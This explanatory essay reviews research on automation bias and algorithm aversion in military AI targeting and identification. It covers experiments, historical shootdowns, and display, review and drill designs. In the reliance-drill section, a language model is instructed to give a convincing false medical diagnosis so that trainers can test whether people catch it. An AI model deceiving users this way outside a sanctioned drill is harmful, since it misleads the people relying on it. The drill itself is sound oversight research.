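*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into two kinds of error. A person who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, for example by approving a strike on a water truck that the software has labelled a launcher. A person who fails to act because the software raised no alarm makes an error of omission, for example by driving past a real launcher that the software didn't flag. Researchers find omissions harder to study because there is often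 no moment when anyone makes a decision.

### Why errors are harder to catch in reliable systems

People pay less attention to a system that has worked well for a long time. In 2016, a few weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's president tried the system and wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". In the fatal crash, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had been watching a film.

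In experiments, people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera cited by Kahn and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that checks of an accurate system rarely find an error. If each check takes five minutes, a reviewer spends an average of 50 minutes to find one error when one assessment in ten is wrong, and about 83 hours when one in a thousand is.

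A more accurate system may be safer even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its alert reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors, so three wrong assessments in every hundred get through. Another is wrong 1 per cent of the time and its bored reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the errors, so fewer than one in a hundred gets through. The second system is most dangerous when conditions change and its error rate rises, because its reviewers may go on checking as little as before.

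### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence on future officers comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, researchers invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to join an experiment, and 236 completed it. Kahn and colleagues published the results in May 2026, comparing the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

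Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The last five were harder, and some had one of the three features completely hidden.

In most rounds, participants then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In a ninth of the conditions, they received no advice.

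For the main comparison, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9 per cent) | 143 (9.0 per cent) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 229 (44.4 per cent) | 718 (45.1 per cent) |

The difference in following wrong advice is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in rejecting right advice is negligible, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice.

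### What the West Point percentages count

The 3.9 per cent probably understates the chance that a cadet follows wrong advice. The size of the totals, 516 and 1,592, suggests that they include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was wrong at random in only about half of those rounds, so the rates of following wrong advice would be 20 out of about 258 (7.8 per cent) and 143 out of about 796 (18 per cent).

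In the same paper, a regression using only the rounds with wrong advice gives nearly the same rates. It estimates 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets' true rate probably lies between 4.4 and 12.1 per cent.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If about 258 of the cadets' trials came with correct advice, 229 rejections would mean they refused it 89 per cent of the time. That rate is probably so high because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. A cadet who had already identified the plane correctly, and kept that answer when the AI agreed, would then count as having rejected the advice.

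The practice scores give a rough estimate of how many first answers needed correcting. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as good as in practice, about 59 of the cadets' 258 answers were wrong, and they corrected 29, or half. The civilians corrected 78 of about 382 wrong answers, or one in five. On this estimate, the cadets also made better use of right advice, which the published percentages don't show. The estimate could be well off, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

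The civilians' practice score was barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement to the adviser's. After the regression adjusts for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower than the civilians', though five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. They responded almost equally to AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' greater response to the tested adviser as a sign of good judgement. Outside the experiment it usually would be, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. An officer who relies on such a label needs to know what the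 testing covered.

The study also has limits that recalculating its results can't fix. The participants were students, and more than half of those invited did not complete the study. Most of the cadets were men, while most of the civilians were women. Public experience of AI grew between the two surveys. The design could not detect errors of omission, because participants in the rounds without advice had no chance to revise their answers. It also didn't separate the effect of West Point's teaching from differences in who applies there. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

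### The survey of 9,000 adults

The civilians came from a larger survey that Horowitz and Kahn (2024) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

Horowitz and Kahn scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are more balanced.

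The data support the curve more strongly than they support this explanation of it. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and here it was right about half the time. The results at the top of the scale also come from few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum. Only 25 people in the survey answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

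Self-confidence had a clearer effect. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with a perfect score did so 18 per cent of the time. A unit might therefore find that its newest analysts are the most likely to rely too much on AI, and that its best analysts are the most likely to resist advice they should take.

The West Point study comes closest to replicating this survey, but two of its three authors also ran the original. No independent team appears to have repeated either study.

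### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much higher rates of deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

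The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

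Making the robot humanlike had little effect on how often participants changed their answers. Even when a plain machine displayed its opinion in a text box, participants reversed 65.1 per cent of the answers it disputed. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it, with an average confidence of about 50 per cent, against 66 or 67 for those who kept theirs. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

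In the aircraft task, the AI probably disputed about half of the first answers, because its advice was right or wrong at random. If so, cadets reversed about 19 per cent of the disputed answers and civilians about 28 per cent. The difference between this and the drone task probably has much to do with the evidence. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the plane's features with a guide, while in the drone task they had to rely on their memory of a symbol that was no longer visible. An officer who can open the original photograph is in a similar position to participants in those aircraft rounds, and one who sees only a label on a map is closer to those in the drone task.

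Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military identification. Their participants were university students and people recruited online, and nobody told them during the task how often the robot was right. The participants wrongly rated the robot's ability above their own, and given that belief, it was reasonable to defer to it. The second experiment reproduced the main result of the first, but no other team seems to have published a replication.

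### AI advice compared with human advice

People who defer to a machine may tend to defer to advice from any source. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robots in the moral loop* with 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imagined war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. Saving all the civilians would mean six million deaths, and saving all the soldiers would mean four million.

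After written advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human changed their answers, just under half of each group. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again, and 16 of them returned to their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again.

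This result and the cadets' similar response to AI and human labels in the aircraft test suggest that replacing software with a human adviser would not by itself remove overreliance.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

Distrust of automation can also be fatal. During catapult launches from American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and intervening makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue against the idea that more human control is always safer.

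*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reviews research finding that people sometimes reject algorithms after watching them make mistakes, even when the algorithms forecast better than people do. In other studies, people preferred algorithmic advice, especially when they were not experts in the subject. Whether people prefer or reject the advice depends partly on the task and on their experience with the system.

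Trust may also recover more slowly than performance. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 study of mistaken image classifications, participants noticed when the advice got worse, and they trusted it less. When the advice improved again, their trust did not return to its original level. Analysts who worked with an image model during a winter when it performed poorly might therefore keep rejecting its alerts after developers have fixed it.

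An experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich shows what soldiers can gain from AI help (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*). The researchers recruited 30 participants and excluded one for technical reasons, leaving 29 serving soldiers. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions using 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Fourteen could use AI search, automatic summaries and highlighted names, and the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

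The AI group scored over six and a half points higher on average, and their estimates of the likelihood of various claims were closer to those of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without AI or a deadline and taken almost four hours on average. A soldier who refused to use the software would therefore have given up an advantage.

The advantage came mainly from short factual questions, such as how many people were injured. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that required a longer argument. The AI search also failed both trick questions. In one, it listed other nations as having taken part in the American air strike that followed, when none had. The sample was small, and one of the researchers worked for the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Nitzl and colleagues measured the quality of the answers but did not count how often soldiers accepted wrong output or ignored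 correct output.

### What time pressure changes

Neither the aircraft test nor the German experiment compared AI advice with and without a deadline. In the aircraft test, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds with AI advice. But those rounds had both more time pressure and hidden features, so either could have caused the difference.

A medical experiment separates the two better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In half the cases, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

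| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right answers overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

For the third row, the researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Wrong advice did not mislead people more often under the time limit, though the experiment could have missed a modest change. The resulting errors were larger with the limit, but with 19 cases in each condition, that could be chance.

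Help from the AI reduced the average error, yet it overturned 38 right answers and corrected only 29 wrong ones. This can happen because a small change near the threshold is enough to make a right answer wrong. A commander deciding whether to strike also faces a yes-or-no choice, so a lower average error does not guarantee better decisions.

Counting reversed answers also misses people who move only part of the way. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

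weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20 per cent, the AI says 60 and the expert settles on 40, the expert has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on a related measure, and the experts gave the AI more weight under the time limit. More experienced experts relied on it less.

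Results from other experiments on deadlines are mixed. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made participants rely more on AI advice and use it less well, and accuracy fell slightly. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found only a marginal rise in overreliance when the advice came after a person's own first answer. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found more dependence on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study that found less. The results may differ partly because reading advice takes time, so people in a great hurry sometimes skip it.

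Relying more on AI when time is short can be the right choice. Suppose an AI system is right 80 per cent of the time, and an analyst is right 90 per cent of the time with ten minutes to decide and 70 per cent with ten seconds. If they disagree and nothing else is known, it is usually better to use the analyst's answer after ten minutes and the AI system's after ten seconds. The extra reliance is a bias only if it goes beyond what the analyst's loss of accuracy justifies.

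People can also rely too much on automated advice when they have no deadline. Participants in the drone experiments did so even though they could think for as long as they liked. In the British Post Office scandal, managers trusted a faulty accounting system for years despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

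During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misclassified both aircraft. It could identify and attack targets by itself in automatic mode, while in semi-automatic mode it identified them and the crew decided whether to fire.

In some of that year's friendly fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person made an error of commission by confirming an attack on a misidentified aircraft. But the crews had learned to make this error. According to the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that crews trained with "rote drills" instead of practising judgement.

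The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005. It described a chain of human and machine failures and criticised the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as unsuited to the mission. The Army had favoured automatic mode for its speed, which makes sense against ballistic missiles because they leave very little time to decide. But friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles in that war, so a quick "hostile" label was much less reliable than crews had learned to assume.

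### USS Vincennes in 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes trusted their ship's Aegis system too little when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The system correctly showed a climbing aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

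This was algorithm aversion only if the crew understood what Aegis was showing and rejected it, rather than misreading the display under stress. The West Point paper describes them as rejecting the system's output. The 2024 study, which shares an author with it, reports only that they did not seem to recognise the correct information. The distinction affects the remedy, because greater trust in Aegis would not have helped a crew that believed Aegis was showing a descending plane.

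The Navy also gave people a larger role than the Army did. Several sailors helped identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do so automatically. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. It also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, sailors had to assume that the contact was an enemy. A sailor following that rule may attack a civilian aircraft without any bias for or against the software.

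Patriot and Aegis had similar automatic functions, so the contrast between how the Army and Navy used them shows how much an organisation's rules affect how people use a machine. It can't show which approach is safer, because a few disasters, in different wars and 15 years apart, are weak evidence of how often either service made the right decision.

### Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a suspected militant. Its anonymous sources said they used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently.

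Kahn and colleagues doubt these reports. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. There are no public logs of review times to check either version against. Rules may also have differed between units or changed from month to month, so one officer's account of 20-second reviews is weak evidence about the whole campaign.

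Even if the 20-second figure is correct, it does not measure automation bias, because nobody can trace a target to its sources in that time. If superiors allowed only 20 seconds, the officers had no chance to show whether they would have caught the errors. Overreliance is a more likely explanation if the officers could have taken an hour and chose not to.

### Individual bias, orders and staffing

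Suppose an officer must decide on 12 targets an hour, but a proper check takes ten minutes, so the officer can check only six. If the other six are approved unchecked, half of the software's errors will pass on average, even if the officer is sceptical and catches every error in the first six. A daily quota of approved targets or a cut in the number of reviewers has the same effect. Officials have blamed both overreliance and staff cuts for the strike on the school in Minab, and one may have encouraged the other.

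Orders can also replace an officer's judgement. If a commander permits strikes on any target with a score above 90 per cent, and the scores are accurate, up to one target in ten may be wrong. The officer who applies the rule accepts an error rate that the commander chose. Kahn and colleagues similarly fault senior officers who write procedures telling personnel to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants.

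An investigator can separate these causes with a few comparisons, starting with the time a check needs and the time officers had. If officers had enough time, the investigator should be able to tell from the logs whether they opened the original sources or approved the target from the summary. A unit could also give some reviewers twice as long for the same cases. If those reviewers caught many more errors, the shortage of time was probably to blame. If they caught no more, the unit would have to look at their skills, their sources or their trust in the software.

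Investigators can also compare how the same officers treat AI advice and equally accurate advice from a person. If the officers accept wrong advice from the AI and the person equally often, the problem is deference to advice in general. Investigators should count correct alerts that officers dismissed as well, because a unit that examines only mistaken strikes will find automation bias but miss algorithm aversion.

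## Displays, reviews and drills that make people check

An officer who has enough time and no bias towards the software can still miss its errors if the screen makes them hard to see. Designers can make checking quicker or force the officer to think before approving an assessment. Commanders can add a second reviewer, and trainers can plant errors to see who catches them. Most experiments on these methods tested civilians on tasks involving puzzles, trivia or meals. The experiments show which designs tend to work better, but their percentages don't carry over to a command post.

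### Explanations and direct checks

An explanation gives the AI's reasons for an answer, while a direct check lets the user test the answer against evidence. If software labels a building a barracks, its explanation might be "long, low building inside a naval compound". For a direct check, the screen could show the image the software used next to the newest one, at the same scale and with both dates. A user who notices a new fence and a playground in the newest image can reject the label without knowing how the software chose it.

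The closest experiments to this used mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of a maze's four exits was real. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested an exit. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its route, either drawn on the maze or written as a list of moves. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

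In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference. In the largest, at 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The written list contained the same route but did not help, because readers had to trace every move themselves. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

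Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. This supports putting old and new images side by side, but only indirectly, because none of these studies asked people to compare photographs. The blue line is harder to copy because the software could colour the error only by knowing where the walls were. If software already knew that a barracks had become a school, it wouldn't need a person to notice the change.

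### Why an explanation can raise trust without raising accuracy

A language model can argue for a wrong answer about as well as for a right one. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT explain both right and wrong answers to obscure factual questions. In August 2024, 308 American adults rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. Ratings averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The explanations made participants more confident but barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

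| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Time taken when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 per cent | 21.8 per cent | 53 seconds |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 per cent | 17.2 per cent | 63 seconds |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4 per cent | 31.8 per cent | 83 seconds |
| All three | 79.9 per cent | 23.1 per cent | 86 seconds |

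On these figures, explanations alone produce more correct answers than sources alone only if the AI is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. A commander who fears a mistaken strike much more than a missed target might prefer sources even with a very accurate system, because sources help most when the AI is wrong.

Participants opened a source in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases that offered any. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the documents in the same window as the AI's answer. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims, with up to five minutes per claim. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation.

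An early trial of that study suggests that the question on the screen also affects whether people check the evidence. When Warren and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study the AI's influence, so they changed the question to ask whether people would use its prediction. A military designer who wants people to check could ask "What is this building?" instead of "Accept this identification?"

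Explanations sometimes expose an error by contradicting themselves. In the ChatGPT study, one wrong answer put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but its figures came to about half. Participants did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 wrong explanations did.

People are also unreliable judges of whether an answer is well supported. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, reviewers rated 240 AI responses, including some about whether an approaching object was a ship. The reviewers generally found the responses plausible but gave them only 2.43 out of 5 for showing what they were based on, and disagreed widely about that score.

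Confidence figures may help more if they are well calibrated. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's certainty improved how people used its advice, although they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy backed a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Nias and colleagues, summarising its work from 1996, report that overload, time pressure and ambiguity change how people perceive and interpret information. A display therefore has to present the right data in a form that a stressed person can take in.

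The Vincennes crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending. A sailor who reads altitude as a changing number has to remember the previous value and compare it with the current one. If the screen plots the last few minutes of altitude as a line, the sailor can see at once whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

Adding warnings can make things worse. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the pilots put the plane into a stall. So many alerts followed that the crew found it very hard to recognise what was happening, according to the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues. A military display could avoid this by showing the fact that most strongly contradicts the current identification at the top and leaving minor faults for later.

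*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a larger change. It argues that most systems explain only the answer the machine has chosen, and that they should instead help users weigh several hypotheses. For an unknown aircraft, the screen could list the evidence for and against "airliner" in one column and "fighter" in another. A crew with 90 seconds could perhaps read three facts per column. This format would have shown the Vincennes crew that the aircraft was climbing, as evidence against an attack, but it doesn't give a quick answer to a crew that needs one.

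### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A forced step makes users do something before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such steps with ordinary explanations in an analysis of 199 people. The researchers showed participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, using suggestions from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had to answer first and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

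When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw its answer and explanation immediately and 27 per cent for those with a forced step. The forced steps therefore reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. There was no significant difference between the three steps.

Forced steps made almost no difference across all meals, with 57 per cent correct with them and 56 per cent without. Since people did much better with forced steps when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation gives 67 per cent correct on those meals with forced steps and 72 per cent without, so the steps probably also led people to reject good advice more often.

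*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* measured the cost in seconds. In its second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens, with or without a countdown. With the countdown, the results were:

| | AI's answer first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per puzzle | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Wrong or second-best AI answers accepted | 59 per cent | 44 per cent |
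| Overall accuracy | 74 per cent | 76 per cent |

Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, so a person would finish about 65 puzzles in an hour instead of 88. The gain in overall accuracy was too small to rule out chance. Without a countdown, the order hardly affected how long people took or how often they relied on bad advice.

A unit could limit the burden of this step by requiring a first answer only for difficult cases and for reviewers with a record of accepting too many errors. People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles, answering first raised this group's accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent, while other participants gained little. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, so the unit should test it on its own staff.

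Reviewers should also record their confidence before they see the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. High confidence after seeing the AI's answer may therefore just mean that the reviewer has adopted it.

### Delays, required reasons and habitual clicking

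A delay before approval helps only if the user spends it checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people spent longer on higher-stakes decisions but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although the evidence for that trend was weak. A 30-second delay on 1,000 approvals would also use more than eight hours of staff time. The delay would be more useful to reviewers if the screen showed the newest image and hid the "approve" button until the delay ended.

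The effect of requiring a reason for an override depends on what the officer is overriding. The rule encourages overreliance if officers must write a reason to reject the AI's advice but can accept it with one click. Requiring a reason to bypass a warning, such as one about old data on the Iranian target lists, makes it more work to be careless. For ordinary advice, a unit could ask for one piece of evidence whether the officer accepts or rejects it.

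Users learn to click through these steps without checking when the steps rarely lead to anything. If 49 warnings in 50 turn out not to matter, an officer soon stops reading them, and may pick the first reason on the menu every time or paste "checked, no change" into the box. Supervisors can look for identical reasons and for approvals given within a second of the delay ending. Removing warnings that don't change decisions usually works better than punishing officers for clicking through, which would only lead them to vary the reasons they enter.

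Tesla's experience suggests that drivers' inattention can persist despite alerts. The driver in the first fatal American Autopilot crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into the updated system, according to Kahn and colleagues.

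Forced steps can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forced steps reduced the bias caused by AI recommendations. The steps did especially poorly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption adds mental load and can worsen performance, which is a risk for a crew already busy tracking several missiles.

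### Second reviewers

A second reviewer adds most when he or she has not seen the first answer. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of its correct assessments. If their mistakes are unrelated, the possible arrangements give these results:

| Arrangement | AI errors missed | Correct assessments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
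| Second reviewer repeats the first's approval four times out of five | 17 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Two blind reviewers, either can reject | 4 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Two blind reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 10 per cent | 3 per cent |

Real reviewers would do worse than the last two rows suggest, because a blurred image that misleads one person will often mislead the next. The choice between those rows depends on which mistake does more harm. Letting either reviewer reject an assessment suits a strike on a building in a town, but it would hold up almost a fifth of correct warnings about incoming missiles.

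Two signatures amount to one check when the second person has only the first person's summary, can't open the original source or has no real power to refuse. They may amount to less than one if each signer assumes the other has checked. A unit can test for this by counting refusals. At the error rates above, a blind second reviewer would wrongly reject about 50 of 500 correct assessments that the first had approved. A second signer who has refused none of them is either exceptionally accurate or not checking.

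Commanders can also assign someone to argue against an assessment. In two minutes, this reviewer could write the strongest argument that the supposed barracks is a school and name one observation that would settle the question. But a persuasive reviewer may get a correct assessment rejected. In 1976 the US government brought in outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the CIA's estimates of Soviet military strength. The CIA revised its estimates, but Team B turned out to have exaggerated several Soviet programmes. The reviewer should therefore be able to demand another observation, but not to decide whether the assessment stands.

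When a unit doesn't have time to review everything thoroughly, it can review a sample. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 approved targets are wrong. A random sample of 50 would include one wrong target on average, and would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. If each thorough review takes 20 minutes, a team of 20 could finish the sample in under an hour. If half of the wrong targets are among 100 buildings in towns, a sample of 50 drawn only from those buildings would include five wrong targets on average. The unit should still include some random cases from elsewhere. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which cases will be sampled.

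### Reliance drills

In a reliance drill, trainers deliberately put errors into AI advice to see whether users catch them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) compares this to the fake scam emails companies send to their own employees. Trainers can edit the AI's answers by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was told to give a convincing false answer. It attributed an abnormal heart sound to the wrong heart defect and gave a fluent medical explanation.

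Hunter and colleagues also work through a military case. Operators at a command post watch for hostile activity while an AI system analyses satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance and alerts them to threats. The drill has five steps:

1. Choose the errors. Trainers prepare a range from mild, such as slightly overstating a harmless signal, to potentially lethal. The range shows leaders what kinds of error get through in exchange for the time the AI saves.
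2. Assess the risk. Because a planted error could kill someone, the drill takes place only in a training environment. It lasts long enough to test whether operators stay alert.
3. Run the drill. Operators have to find the errors by comparing the AI's conclusions with other data. Trainers flag those who miss errors, especially obvious ones, as possibly over-reliant.
4. Look for harm. At the debriefing, trainers tell operators about mental health support, since the exercise is intense.
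5. Correct the problem. If many operators miss the same things, the unit changes its procedures, for example by adding a checklist for AI threat analyses.

The first step also needs to include errors of omission. Trainers could delete the alert for a real launcher and see whether anyone finds the launcher in the images. They should also include correct alerts that seem surprising, because an operator who expects tricks can pass a drill by rejecting everything that looks odd.

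Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they would have done better without the AI. Trainers therefore need a comparison group that works on the same cases unaided. If that group also misses a planted error, the case was simply hard.

### Scoring a drill

A good score has to reflect both kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Trainers can measure it with three figures:

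- errors caught = planted errors rejected / all planted errors
- correct advice rejected = correct assessments rejected / all correct assessments
- time taken = the time from the assessment's appearance to the operator's final decision

If operators record a first answer, trainers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance more exactly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. Among these, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the user switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that the user does not switch to. This avoids the problem in the West Point figures, where a cadet who already agreed with the AI could count as having rejected it.

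Suppose an eight-hour exercise contains 200 assessments, 20 of them with planted errors. An operator catches 14 errors (70 per cent) and rejects 18 of the 180 correct assessments (10 per cent). After a stern debriefing, the operator catches 18 errors (90 per cent) but rejects 54 correct assessments (30 per cent). The gap between the two rates is 60 percentage points both times, which suggests that the operator has become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct assessments from incorrect ones.

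Errors are rarer in real work. If 2 per cent of 1,000 assessments were wrong, that suspicion would lead the operator to catch four more errors than before but also to reject 196 more correct assessments. The average time per assessment could also rise above the 2.4 minutes that the exercise allows, leaving some cases unexamined.

Twenty planted errors are also too few to judge one person. An operator who catches 14 could have a true detection rate between about 48 and 85 per cent, so trainers should combine results across the unit before they rank designs or procedures. People watch a reliable system less closely, so they would probably catch a smaller share of errors when one assessment in a thousand is wrong than in an exercise where one in ten is wrong.

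Hunter and colleagues propose a trial to test whether drills work. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. A third of the students would work without AI, a third with AI, and a third with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. They did not run the trial, and field results from military units seem to be scarce. They worry that drills may hurt morale, make people reject good advice, or drive people to AI tools that nobody monitors.

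### What training changes

There is little direct evidence on training. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did, but it is unclear from the study whether their education was the reason. People also form habits by using a system. According to studies that Kahn and colleagues review, drivers can start to misuse driver assistance after only a few trips, and those who first use a very capable system may carry their trust over to a weaker one. An officer who switches language models could do the same.

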